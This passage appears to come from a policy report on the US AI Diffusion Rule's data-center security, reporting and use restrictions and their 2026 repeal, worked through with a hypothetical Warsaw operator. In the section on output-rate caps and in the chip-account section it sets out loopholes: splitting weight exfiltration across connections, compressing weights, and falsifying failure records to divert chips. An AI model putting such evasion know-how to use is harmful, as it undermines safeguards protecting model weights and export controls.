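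The strictest rules in paragraph 15, which protected controlled model weights, would seldom have mattered to the Warsaw company, because it could not store such weights at a Polish site that it owned and operated. They would have mattered if an American company had operated the building. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) points out that paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 also applied to facilities that received controlled weights under License Exception AIA. A German company could fill a data hall in Frankfurt with H100s without meeting the requirements of any of the three paragraphs, as long as it kept no controlled weights there.

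The operator had to keep the weights on dedicated devices that no other organization used. It then had to review every interface that gave even indirect access to the weights, decide what output rate each one needed, monitor the output, and cap it at that rate. If that rate would let someone extract the weights in six months or less, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined programming interface, which it had to review and secure against model theft.

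The cap is aimed at an attacker who already controls a server and disguises pieces of the model as ordinary traffic. A slower connection gives the defenders more time to notice. Take a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, which makes one terabyte. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the rate at which the whole file gets out in exactly six months is

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,768,000 seconds ≈ 63,400 bytes per second.

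That is about half a megabit per second, much slower than an ordinary home internet connection. The table applies the test to three hypothetical interfaces.

| Interface | Permitted output | Time to extract one terabyte | Narrow interface required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' remote login over a one-gigabit line | 125,000,000 bytes per second | 2.2 hours | Yes |
| Chat service producing 50,000 word fragments per second, at four bytes each | 200,000 bytes per second | 58 days | Yes |
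| Remote login capped at a low rate | 50,000 bytes per second | 231 days | No |

A chat service already works through a narrow interface, since customers send text and get text back. The operator would have had to review it but probably not redesign it. The engineers' connection is a bigger problem, because a person with general remote access can run any command and copy any file. Capping it at 50,000 bytes per second would have satisfied the test and left plenty of bandwidth for typing commands, but transferring a large log file would have been slow.

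The test had two weaknesses. BIS applied it to each interface separately. Ten connections, each capped at 50,000 bytes per second, would all have passed, but an attacker who controlled all ten could have taken the terabyte in 23 days. BIS also did not specify whether to measure the weights before or after compression. Engineers can often shrink a model to half a byte per parameter with a modest loss of quality. The capped login in the table would then fail the test, because an attacker could take the compressed weights through it in 116 days.

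### Chips in transit and at the end of their lives

Under paragraph 16, the company and its chip supplier had to agree on a shipment security plan that included vetted carriers, an unbroken record of who held the goods, protection against theft and tampering, and an inspection and count on arrival. The company was responsible for tracking the chips in transit, even if the supplier had hired the carrier. A buyer in Warsaw would have had to write these duties into its purchase contract, and its suppliers might have charged for them.

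The company had 30 days to report any theft, loss or tampering to BIS. That is a generous deadline, because a stolen pallet of H100s fits in a truck and could cross several borders in a month. FedRAMP has since proposed much shorter deadlines for a different kind of event, security incidents in cloud services. According to Mondaq's *Leveling Up* (2026), a provider at the High level, which FedRAMP now calls Class D, would have between 15 minutes and an hour.

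Paragraph 17 required verifiable procedures for wiping and disposing of old chips so that they could not enable prohibited activities. BIS did not prescribe a method. Wiping the servers, shredding the boards and keeping a certificate listing each serial number would presumably have been enough, but most owners would rather sell used H100s, which can still be worth thousands of dollars each.

Selling was difficult. If a university in Kraków had wanted 200 of the Warsaw company's old chips, the sale would have needed a license or some other authorization. The university could have bought 200 new chips from abroad under the small-order exception, but that exception did not cover transfers within a country, as Perkins Coie notes. BIS probably wanted to stop companies from buying chips under one status and passing them on to firms that could not get that status. As a side effect, destroying usable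 chips became the simplest way to comply.

### Screening the staff

Paragraph 18 required a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data center or its systems, including remote administrators. People with unescorted access had to pass specific checks. The first was against the Treasury's sanctions lists, which anyone can search.

The second check concerned work history. BIS wrote that the company should exclude anyone who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service in the embargoed group, or for any organization on the Entity List or the sanctions lists. People who had worked for other companies headquartered in the embargoed group could get access, but only after extra vetting of any remaining ties or obligations. BIS set no time limit on either requirement.

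In Poland, the rule would have affected more people than BIS may have expected. Belarus is in the embargoed group, and many Belarusian programmers have moved to Poland since 2020. Belarusian men generally have to do military service. If conscription counts as employment by a military, a programmer who served for a year at 19 and later fled the regime could not have entered the server hall alone. An engineer who had worked for Huawei, which is on the Entity List, would have faced the same restriction. Because the rule was based on past employers rather than nationality, a Chinese citizen who had worked only for Polish firms could have passed.

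The company could have let excluded people in with an escort, which works for a visiting repair technician but not for a shift supervisor. It would also have needed advice on whether Polish employment and data protection law allowed it to ask these questions and act on the answers. Paragraph 18 has no exception for local law.

BIS also required a program against insider threats, meaning employees who steal, sabotage or help an outsider do so. The program had to follow a CISA guide and pay particular attention to people who could give others access to the chips or allow prohibited uses. ISO 27001 auditors look at background checks and disciplinary procedures, but they do not normally expect a commercial data center to have a standing team that looks for insider threats.

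### Why the security paragraphs came due later

Compliance with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 was due on January 15, 2026, eight months after the rest of the rule. Perkins Coie says the extra time was for companies to put the measures in place. In the preamble, BIS explained only the general May 2025 compliance date, which it set to give companies time to study the rule and comment on it.

The practical explanation is consistent with the work involved. Paragraphs 16 and 17 mainly require contracts and procedures, which a company can write in a few weeks. To comply with the other three paragraphs, the Warsaw company would have needed construction work, new equipment, several shifts of guards, checks on its existing staff and an outside assessment.

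Because of the delay, a company approved in June 2025 could have received thousands of chips about seven months before it had to meet the baseline. Until then, the main safeguard was paragraph 1, which required an applicant to have either a track record of meeting security standards or a credible plan to meet them. The Warsaw company had no record of securing this kind of equipment, so the End-User Review Committee would have had to rely on its plan.

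### Finding an assessor and paying for it

FedRAMP's public list had roughly 40 recognized assessors around the time BIS published the rule. BIS accepted only those with a completed High certification, and it did not publish how many qualified. Most were American firms serving American government contractors, and demand for their services would have risen sharply in the second half of 2025 as holders worldwide prepared for the same deadline.

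New firms could not have filled the gap in time. FedRAMP tells prospective assessors to expect at least a year in the accreditation program of the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation before they can seek recognition. A Polish audit firm starting on the day BIS published the rule would, at best, have been able to seek recognition when the deadline arrived. It would then have needed to take a cloud provider through a High certification before BIS would accept its assessments.

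At the same time, FedRAMP's team of more than 80 people, including contractors, was reportedly going to shrink to about 20, according to Adam Shnider of Coalfire, a recognized assessor (*Embracing the FedRAMP Wave of Change*, 2025). Later that month, FedRAMP announced an overhaul intended to automate much of its assessment work. BIS had therefore tied a worldwide requirement to a domestic program that was about to change its staffing and methods, and would eventually rename its levels.

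Evidence on the cost of FedRAMP authorization is poor. In January 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that estimates ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, with little data on actual spending. Security Boulevard's *GAO Report Details FedRAMP ATO Challenges and Costs* (2024) lists initial accreditation costs reported by 13 cloud providers, which totaled $12.4 million, averaged about $950,000 and ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million. FedScoop's *Inside what cloud service providers spend to get FedRAMP authorized* is older but may be a better guide to the Warsaw site, because the four providers interviewed all owned their infrastructure. Their median cost was $2.25 million and the highest was a little over $4 million.

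None of these figures covers the High level alone, which takes more work than the level below it. They also come from companies seeking a full authorization, which includes steps that BIS did not require, and they may leave out the cost of guards and building work that it did require. Congress ordered better cost reporting in 2022, but FedRAMP was still proposing in 2026 to collect data on what providers pay their assessors, according to the law firm Wiley's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process*.

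At the earlier assumption of €30,000 per chip with its server, 14,000 H100s cost €420 million. Spending €5 million on compliance, more than any provider in these surveys reported, would have added about 1%. For a company with 2,000 chips, the same €5 million would have added about 8%, before the yearly assessment and the guards' wages. Small operators therefore had good reason to complain about the cost. For larger ones, time was the bigger problem, since consultants commonly quoted a year or more for a full FedRAMP authorization.

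An attestation was not necessarily strong evidence of compliance, because the company being assessed hires and pays the assessor, according to FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services*. In a request for comment, FedRAMP complained that assessment reports persistently fell short on documentation and accuracy of testing. FedRAMP could find these faults because its own staff read the reports. BIS would have received attestations from data centers in dozens of countries, and it had far fewer people with the expertise to question them.

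### How the standard compares with RAND's levels

In 2024 RAND researchers published a scale of five security levels for protecting model weights, based on who is trying to steal them. The first level can stop amateurs, and the second can stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. The third is meant to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders. The fourth should hold against ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies, and the fifth against the same agencies when they make the theft a top priority. RAND judged that the fifth level was not yet achievable and would need years of work and government help.

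RAND did not rate the BIS requirements, so any comparison is an inference. Several of the requirements match RAND's main recommendations, including the limits on interfaces that expose the weights, the insider-threat program and the layered defenses. RAND also recommended confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip processes it, but Supplement No. 10 does not mention it. Overall, the requirements look closest to RAND's third security level. They would have hindered a criminal gang or a dishonest employee, but probably not China's main intelligence services if they had decided to get in.

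FedRAMP High was not meant to eliminate the security risk on its own, because the US government keeps its classified data on systems with stricter rules. BIS tried to reduce the remaining risk by controlling where the most valuable model weights could go.

### Industry's objections and the replies

The large American cloud companies did not campaign against the security standards. Microsoft's February 2025 post against the numerical limits, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, also asked the administration to give the Commerce Department enough resources to apply the standards. In *Winning the AI race*, Smith (2025) again argued to the Senate in May for standards without caps. Microsoft did complain that the whole rule was too complex, at 41 pages in the Federal Register.

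Microsoft's position also suited its business. The biggest American cloud companies already had FedRAMP High authorizations for some of their services at home, along with the necessary staff and paperwork. Each new site abroad would still have needed its own guards and checks, but the companies knew the standard and the assessors. The Warsaw company would have had to build all of this from scratch. If Washington had dropped the caps and kept the standards, as Microsoft wanted, security rules would have become the main barrier keeping local operators from buying chips in large numbers.

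For those operators, the obvious objection was that BIS gave no credit for certificates they already held. FedRAMP later moved slightly in their direction. InfusionPoints (2026), a security consultancy, described a proposal to let cloud providers use ISO certificates to reach the first validation level of FedRAMP's new process. The proposal supports giving ISO certificates some credit, but it also shows that FedRAMP's managers saw them as evidence for the lowest level, far below High.

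A harder objection to answer is that most of the 410 controls protect data, but if the Warsaw site held no controlled weights, the chips were what needed protecting. An assessor could spend weeks on encryption settings that do nothing to prevent the theft of servers. Guards, serial numbers and inspections would have covered most of that risk for much less money.

Defenders of strict standards reply that chips can be misused without leaving the building. An intruder who takes over the site's software can run models on its H100s from anywhere, and ordinary security controls are the main protection against this. The Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues more broadly that spreading AI without security could spread dangerous capabilities irreversibly. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticizes planners for mostly treating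 AI data centers like any others, without specific security requirements, even though a successful attack could expose a model's weights. Both arguments are strongest for sites that hold valuable models. A lighter baseline for National holders without controlled weights would have answered much of the objection, but BIS applied the same baseline to all holders.

BIS took a lighter approach in its May 2025 guidance, which Mandy Pote (2025) summarized for Coalfire's clients in *An Update to the AI Diffusion Rule*. Exporters were to treat a data center without suitable cyber, physical and supply chain security as a warning sign of diversion. BIS recommended that they ask the data center for security attestations, and Pote adds that it is best to confirm these with a site visit or a qualified third party. This would have been much easier for the Warsaw company, but it would have left the judgment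 of its security to a seller who earns money only if the sale goes through.

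## Reporting, limits on use and loss of status

Once approved, a status holder had to account to BIS for its chips, keep certain customers and uses out of its data centers, and report its own failures. No company did this for a full year. A newly approved holder could realistically have filed its first chip account on August 1, 2025, after the government had announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Warsaw example assumes that the rule stayed in force and that BIS approved the company's 20-megawatt site in the autumn of 2025.

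### The company's calendar for 2026

Under the BIS regulation, paragraph 10 of Supplement No. 10 required an accounting of chips each February 1 and August 1. Section 748.15, in AGORA's copy, required separate reports two weeks before each of those dates.

| Date | What the company owed |
|---|---|
| January 15 | Stock report for July to December, and compliance with the delayed security paragraphs |
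| February 1 | Chip account |
| July 15 | Stock report for January to June |
| August 1 | Chip account |
| Once a year | Outside assessor's security attestation |
| Within 30 days of the event | Report of any theft, loss or tampering |
| No stated deadline | Notice that the company had failed to meet a requirement |

The stock reports listed the equipment the company had received under its status and the delivery dates. National holders also had to list their current customers. Under the 2024 program, BIS had asked what holders and their customers used the computing power for, but it did not repeat that question in 2025.

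Companies that reexported chips to a holder also had to report twice a year, giving each buyer's name and address and the quantity, value and classification of the goods. BIS could compare these reports with the holder's own. If a server maker in Taiwan reported shipping 2,500 H100s to Warsaw and the holder's stock report showed 2,300, BIS could have asked about the other 200.

### What went into a chip account

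BIS wanted "a complete facility-specific chip accounting" in two parts, covering the holder and all its parents and subsidiaries. The accounting mattered most for Universal holders, because BIS used the same two dates to measure their 50% limit.

Under paragraph 10(a), the group had to report the quantities and types of chips it had bought, received approval to export, reexported, transferred and installed, along with the recipients of any transfers. But the count of installed chips covered data centers in all destinations "except" Macau, the arms-embargoed countries and "countries not listed" in the allied group, which leaves only the allied group. Read literally, this meant the American company from the earlier example would have listed its chips in Ohio and Norway site by site and left out those in Malaysia. The Warsaw company, whose only site was in Poland, would have had no installed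 chips to list.

This was almost certainly a drafting error, since BIS's concern was chips in the middle group of countries. Without the word "not", the sentence would have covered exactly those countries.

Paragraph 10(b) required a "breakdown" of the total computing power of the holder's corporate group everywhere outside the embargoed countries, so the total included Poland and Malaysia. It also included chips that the holder had transferred but not yet installed. BIS did not define "breakdown". A figure for each country would have let BIS check the 7% limit and the National ceilings, but a single worldwide figure would not. Neither would have shown the number of chips in each middle-group building, though BIS could have asked for that in an audit. A careful company would have listed every site anyway.

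The account also had to include the reason chips had dropped out of the total, whether loss, damage, failure, relocation or resale. The Warsaw company's account for August 1, 2026 might have looked like this.

| Entry | H100s |
|---|---|
| Total on February 1 | 12,000 |
| Received since then | +2,500 |
| Failed and destroyed | −150 |
| Sold to another company under a license | −200 |
| Stolen | −40 |
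| Total on August 1 | 14,110 |
| Of these, still in crates | 500 |

The total comes to about 223 million TPP, far below the ceiling of 3.48 billion for that quarter. Removing the 390 chips from the count also freed an equal amount of room under the ceiling. A dishonest manager could therefore have sold 150 working chips to a smuggler, recorded them as failures, and bought 150 replacements without using any allowance. Paragraph 10 required quantities and types but not serial numbers, so BIS could not have used these accounts to trace an individual chip from delivery to the scrapyard. For that, it would have had to request the disposal records that paragraph 17 required.

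The accounts were also poorly timed for checking the National ceilings, which rose every quarter. A holder with 200,000 H100s in May 2026 would have been about 30,000 over its ceiling. By August 1 the ceiling had risen to nearly 220,000, and the account would have shown no violation. BIS could have found the violation only from the delivery dates in the July 15 stock report, so it needed to read the two sets of reports together.

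### Monitoring, records and self-reporting

Paragraph 11 required the company to keep checking, between reports, that it met every guideline, from ownership to guard patrols, and to examine its end users. If it ever found that it had not met a requirement, it had to notify BIS.

BIS set no minimum level of seriousness and no deadline for this notice, so the company technically had to report a broken perimeter sensor as well as a Chinese intelligence officer on its payroll. It would probably have reported minor faults in batches and telephoned about serious ones, but it would have had to guess what BIS wanted. It also had a reason to stay silent, because it could lose the status by reporting a problem. BIS's general enforcement policy gives companies credit for disclosing violations voluntarily, but BIS did not explain whether that credit applied to this compulsory disclosure.

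The company had to keep its records for five years, the usual period under the EAR. It also had to produce them on request and cooperate with BIS audits of its records and buildings. Section 748.15 provided for periodic reviews, including site visits, and a company could lose its status for refusing to cooperate.

### The ban on frontier training

Paragraph 7 barred a holder and its whole corporate group from training a model with controlled weights outside the allied group without BIS's permission. It also barred them from renting out computing power to train such a model to a customer headquartered outside the allied group, wherever the chips were. The American company could not have rented its Ohio cluster to an Emirati developer for a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations.

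The ban covered training "in whole or in part", so a company could not do even the last tenth of a run in Malaysia. BIS counted every training operation toward the 10^26 threshold, including later fine-tuning, but not the collection and preparation of data. The Warsaw site was large enough to break the rule, since 14,000 H100s running at a third of their peak speed would reach 10^26 operations in a little over eight months.

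An American cloud company without either status faced a milder rule for chips it had bought in the United States. Such a customer raised a "red flag", which required the provider to ask whether the customer planned to export the finished model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer about the license requirement. The red flag also covered American subsidiaries of foreign groups, since BIS looked at the headquarters of the ultimate parent. Paragraph 7 mentions only the customer's own headquarters, so a developer headquartered in California with an Emirati parent would have raised a red flag but would not, on the literal wording, have fallen under the ban.

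Developers who published their weights had a partial exemption. Supplement No. 10 ends by stating that none of its provisions apply to or prevent the intentional publication of weights, data or code. If the Warsaw company had planned to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and publish its weights the next day, the exemption would have protected the publication. Paragraph 7 would probably still have barred the training, because the company would have held unpublished weights above the threshold until then.

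BIS did not restrict inference, meaning the use of a trained model. Holders could rent out chips for inference and sell access to models through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model without receiving its weights. BIS wrote that it would prohibit these services only if it put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. It explained in the preamble that controlling the location of weights and large clusters would let people everywhere keep using even the most advanced models.

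### Fine-tuning and the 25% rule

A holder could fine-tune a model with controlled weights outside the allied group if the extra training took no more than 25% of the operations used for the original. Take a model that an American developer trained with 4 × 10^26 operations. The allowance is

0.25 × 4 × 10^26 = 1 × 10^26 operations.

The limit is generous, because a company that used the same 10^26 operations to train a new model in the same building would have violated the ban.

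BIS did not specify whether repeated rounds of fine-tuning count toward the same limit. The phrase "original AI model" suggests that the base stays at 4 × 10^26, and the safest reading is that all rounds share a single allowance. If each new version counted as an original, the limits would be 1, 1.25 and about 1.56 × 10^26 for the first three rounds. After those three rounds, the model would have received nearly as much training in Malaysia as in the United States.

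The allowance also had the odd effect of leaving proportionally less room to fine-tune models just below the threshold than models above it. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations has uncontrolled weights, so the 25% rule does not apply to it. If the American company fine-tuned it in Malaysia with another 1 × 10^25 operations, the total would reach 10^26, and the company would have done part of the training of a controlled model outside the allied group. The company could therefore add only about 11% more training there, compared with 25% for a model already over the threshold.

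BIS used the same percentage in a separate rule for published models. Anyone could give a published model additional training of up to 2 × 10^25 operations, or 25% if that was more, and keep the result private without it becoming controlled. This rule was more useful to the Warsaw company, which could download a published model and adapt it at its own site but could not keep controlled weights there.

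### Where controlled weights could be stored

Paragraph 8 let a holder store controlled weights anywhere in the allied group. In the middle group, it could store them only in facilities that an allied company owned or operated and that met the security requirements of paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 by January 15, 2026. Because the company did not have to own the facility, a Polish-owned building in Poland could have held an American model's weights if an American company ran it.

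The framework treated fine-tuning a model separately from transferring the resulting weights. If a Polish bank wanted its own version of the 4 × 10^26 model, the American company could fine-tune it for the bank at a site the company operated in Poland, within the 25% limit, and the bank could use it through an API. The bank could not receive the weights without a license, and BIS would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial. Without the weights, the bank would have depended on the American company for as long as it used the model.

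### Barred transfers and uses

Paragraph 4 listed people and organizations to which a holder could not transfer its advanced chips without BIS's permission:

- anyone located or headquartered in the embargoed group;
- people working for a party on the Entity List, the Treasury's main sanctions list or the State Department's nonproliferation sanctions lists;
- people employed by a government in the embargoed group, or presenting a high risk of helping chips reach it.

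Nationality did not matter in the last two groups. The list covered a German engineer working for Huawei but not a Chinese engineer working for a Polish university. BIS left the holder to judge who presented a high risk. The list omitted companies headquartered elsewhere with a Chinese parent, but this had little effect, because sales to them already needed a license and BIS said the list did not remove license requirements.

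Renting computing time was different because the customer never received a chip. Neither paragraph 4 nor paragraph 7 prohibited a Chinese retailer from renting H100s in Malaysia to run a shopping assistant or train a model well below the threshold.

Paragraph 9 made the holder responsible for ensuring that nothing subject to the EAR supported the weapons programs and other activities barred in part 744, or military and intelligence bodies headquartered or located in the embargoed group. BIS could add other military and intelligence bodies by informing the holder, and did not have to publish their names. These could have included the host country's own intelligence service.

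The last part of paragraph 9 barred uses that enable human rights abuses or the repression of democracy, including censorship, "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance" and abusive collection of genetic data. BIS did not explain which country's law determines whether surveillance is unlawful. A police force in the Gulf might monitor critics of the government legally under local law. The ban on "arbitrary" surveillance would probably have covered this, but the cloud company would have had to tell a powerful local customer that its monitoring was barred. Applicants also needed a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to do so.

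Holders could only partly meet a duty to "ensure" any of this, because cloud customers expect privacy and a provider that rents out whole servers may see little more than how heavily those servers are used.

### Penalties

Under paragraph 19, BIS could revoke a company's status "on a national or global basis" for breaking the guidelines. If the American company had exceeded its limit in Malaysia, BIS could have revoked its status there but not in Poland or India, or revoked it everywhere. BIS could have revoked the Warsaw company's approval for Poland alone or for the Czech Republic as well.

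BIS could also refuse the company export licenses and "chip allocations", a term it did not define. Refusing licenses made the penalty much heavier, because a company that lost only its status could have gone back to buying under the national cap. Other penalties under US law remained available, including the Export Control Reform Act's prison sentences of up to 20 years for willful violations and civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction.

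The guidelines have no procedure for taking back equipment, so a company that had filled its site and planned no expansion could probably have kept running after losing its status. The loss would have affected it when it next upgraded or needed replacement servers. The threat of losing status was strongest for companies that were still growing. It was also stronger for Universal holders, whose business in dozens of countries depended on one approval.

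### How BIS could have checked the reports

Most of this system relied on companies' self-reporting. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that rules based on computing power in the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. Ansari also argues that export controls on chips assume that use after sale can be verified and diversion through other countries can be detected, but the controls themselves provide no means of doing either.

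BIS had few people to fill the gap. In early 2025 it had roughly a dozen export control officers abroad, who also checked buyers of every other controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Its head has reportedly called its enforcement understaffed.

Counting chips might still have been manageable. Thirty holders with three foreign sites each would have meant 90 sites, or seven or eight for each officer, and an inspector could have checked a random sample at each site instead of every chip. If 5% of the Warsaw company's 14,000 chips were missing, a sample of 59 would include at least one missing chip 95% of the time. Detecting a 1% shortfall with the same confidence takes a sample of about 300. Sampling requires a list of serial numbers, and the inspector must choose the sample on the spot. BIS could have obtained the serial numbers by adding one column to the chip accounts.

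Checking how customers used the chips would have been much harder. Cloud providers already have some evidence, because they record chip-hours, network layout and power draw for billing, and Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as ready to use. An illegal training run that occupied most of the Warsaw site for eight months would have stood out in those records. A customer who split the work among several providers would have been much harder to detect, because each provider would have seen only its own part.

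Software can also try to recognize training from patterns in power and network use. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten types of model, which would mean mislabeling about 50 of every 1,000 jobs. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who deliberately disguise their work. The classifiers distinguish AI training from other computing, which is easier than predicting whether a run will pass 10^26 operations.

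### What location checks might have added

The ping-time check that BIS suggested to National applicants works because signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Warsaw receives a chip's reply within one millisecond of pinging it, the signal has traveled at most 200 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within 100 kilometers of the server and must be in Poland. A reply from Shenzhen, more than 8,000 kilometers away, would take at least 80 milliseconds. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

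That would have let BIS check every chip cheaply between inspections, with some limits. The chip has to sign its response with a key that nobody can copy to another device, or an ordinary computer could respond in its place. A chip that is switched off or in a crate cannot respond. The method also measures only distance, so it can't reliably show which side of a nearby border a chip is on. It therefore works well for Warsaw but badly for Johor, the Malaysian data center hub next to Singapore.

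BIS did not require these checks on an ongoing basis. Even in the application, it asked only National applicants about them, although Universal holders would probably have owned most of the chips abroad.

Location checks also do not show who is using a chip. To find that out, some researchers propose meters inside the chip that count its operations. According to Ansari, the H100 already has such counters, but its designers built them for debugging and an owner could access them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had begun when BIS released the rule, these meters would have come into wide use between mid-2030 and early 2033, well after 2027, the last year for which BIS had set ceilings.

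## The May 2025 announcement and the November 2026 repeal

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the diffusion rule, BIS announced in a press release that it would rescind and replace the rule. It also told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime, so it never had to check companies' chip accounts. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS removed most of it on November 19, 2026, although many descriptions of the rule treat the May 2025 announcement as its end.

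Two law firms described the May announcement differently. Cassidy Levy Kent, a trade law firm, wrote in *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* that BIS was announcing "the rescission" of the rule. Pillsbury more accurately described the rescission and replacement as planned.

### Why a press release did not repeal the rule

A federal agency repeals a regulation the same way it makes one, by publishing a new rule in the Federal Register. In a press release, it can only state how it intends to use its discretion, and it can reverse that position with another press release.

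This left exporters with a small legal risk. Shipping a large order of H100s to Warsaw without a license after May 15, 2025 still broke the rule as written, and BIS generally has five years to bring a civil case. A later administration could in theory have brought cases over those shipments, but it would probably have lost, because courts are reluctant to punish people who relied on an agency's public assurance. Lenders, who often require borrowers to comply with all export laws, could also reasonably ask whether an unenforced rule still counted.

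According to Pillsbury, companies had to make risk-based decisions about compliance. The decision was easy for an ordinary sale to Poland but harder for a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, as explained below.

BIS paused another rule more clearly that year, by publishing a formal stay in the Federal Register. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions on companies on the Entity List to businesses they own by half or more. The stay suspended the rule for a year, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. Anyone can therefore look up whether the rule applies and when it is due to return.

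According to the same notice, the Export Control Reform Act allows BIS to make such changes without first inviting public comment. BIS could have formally suspended or repealed the diffusion rule within weeks. It probably waited because it wanted to publish the repeal together with a replacement, and the replacement took much longer than expected.

The plans for the replacement also changed. In the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS wrote that it intended to rescind "portions" of the diffusion rule's changes and issue a more streamlined framework for deploying American AI abroad. The blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported that a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" reached the White House for review on February 26, 2026. The rule BIS published in November had a different title and consisted mostly of new restrictions.

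On November 19, 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the head of the Government Accountability Office to determine whether the press release was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, Pillsbury reported. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them. If the press release counted as a rule, BIS should have submitted it, and Congress could have voted to overturn the decision to stop enforcement. The president could have vetoed the resolution, so the request was mainly a way to put pressure on the administration.

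### The reasons for withdrawal and the case for the rule

According to Cassidy Levy Kent, BIS gave three reasons in the press release: the framework imposed unnecessary burdens on industry, created tension with trading partners put in a "second tier", and "stifled American innovation".

Of the three reasons given, the diplomatic one had the most evidence behind it, after the protests from Brussels, Warsaw and Bern. The claim about burdens was fair for smaller cloud companies, though most buyers could have used the small-order exception with little paperwork. The claim about innovation was the weakest, because the rule had not yet forced anyone to cancel a data center and would have restricted where American companies put their chips more than what they could invent.

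The rule's main defenders, Anthropic and the Center for a New American Security, had argued for it before the announcement. Their position implied revising the country groups and caps but keeping the worldwide license requirement, which would have let the government see where large numbers of chips were going.

Later events partly support the defenders. After May 2025, exporters again needed no license to ship H100s to a local buyer in Malaysia or Singapore. In November 2026, BIS began requiring one because it considered the risk of diversion there too high. The diffusion rule would have required licenses there and elsewhere from the start. But it would not have solved the whole problem, because it did nothing to stop a Chinese company from renting a large number of chips in Malaysia, as long as the company stayed below the threshold for frontier training. BIS closed that gap only in 2026.

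While BIS prepared the replacement, it relied on guidance, publishing three documents on the day of the announcement. One warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere could break US export rules. Another warned that companies might need a license if they knew a customer was training AI models for Chinese weapons or military intelligence. The last listed signs of diversion and the checks exporters should make.

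### What the pause did not cover

BIS had rearranged older rules when it wrote the framework, so pausing the framework raised doubts about those as well.

Since November 17, 2023, exporters had needed a license to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the embargoed group, even if the buyer was elsewhere. BIS had put that requirement in section 744.23 of the EAR. Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the diffusion rule moved it to section 742.6. When BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, companies asked whether the requirement had lapsed too. On a literal reading, BIS had removed it from section 744.23 and then announced that it would not enforce the rule that added it to section 742.6.

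In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, more than a year after the announcement, BIS confirmed that the 2023 requirement had never stopped applying. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says the guidance closed an ambiguity left by the rollback. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* makes the same point and describes the pause as covering only certain new compliance requirements. An exporter that had shipped H100s to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary in late 2025 without a license had therefore broken a rule that was in force.

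The framework's permissions were harder to interpret than its duties. License Exception Low Processing Performance, the exception for small orders, had been available since January 13, 2025, and BIS had not deleted it. It was unclear whether a seller could still use it in 2026 to send 1,000 H100s to Kazakhstan, which had been under a license requirement since 2023. BIS had promised not to enforce the new duties, which was different from withdrawing the new permissions, but it had also announced that it would repeal the whole rule. A careful exporter would have applied for a license, because if BIS no longer recognized the exception, relying on it would have violated a license requirement older than the diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster later wrote that parts of the rule that repeated earlier BIS guidance had been unclear.

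The delayed security requirements in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement No. 10 formally came due on January 15, 2026, eight months after BIS had stopped enforcing the rule that contained them.

### Whether anyone received either status

No company is publicly known to have applied for or received Universal or National status. BIS would have listed approved companies in Supplement No. 7 to Part 748, but it did not publish applications, so a company could have applied early in 2025 without public notice. The bulletin *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES* introduced export filing code C77 for National holders alongside C76 for Universal ones, but the codes show only that the filing system was ready for shipments.

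Companies had little reason to hurry to apply. Until May 15, 2025, the old rules still let them buy chips for Poland or Malaysia without a license. National applicants also needed an arrangement between their government and Washington, and no country is known to have concluded one under the framework. By early May, press reports had made clear that the rule was unlikely to survive.

BIS repealed the diffusion rule in an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), writing that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced".

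### What the November 2026 rule removed and kept

BIS released the new rule in mid-November and published it in the Federal Register on November 19 (91 FR 74970), the day it took effect. Unusually, the press release (BIS 2026) credits the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which wrote it and directed BIS to issue it. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, following an executive order.

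Most of it concerns remote access to chips, exports to five countries and the companies that make chips for others. The repeal comes last in the summary. BIS wrote that it was rescinding the worldwide license requirement and the other regulatory changes from the diffusion rule. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter, gives a longer list of what went:

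- License Exception AIA and the small-order exception;
- Supplement No. 5 to Part 740, with its list of allied countries;
- classification 4E091, along with the definition of model weights and the special rule for weights produced abroad;
- the data center validated end user framework in section 748.15.

Morrison Foerster confirms that the rule removed the classification for model weights and several license exceptions, but says it removed "most of" the framework, not all of it. BIS kept the exception for chip manufacturing.

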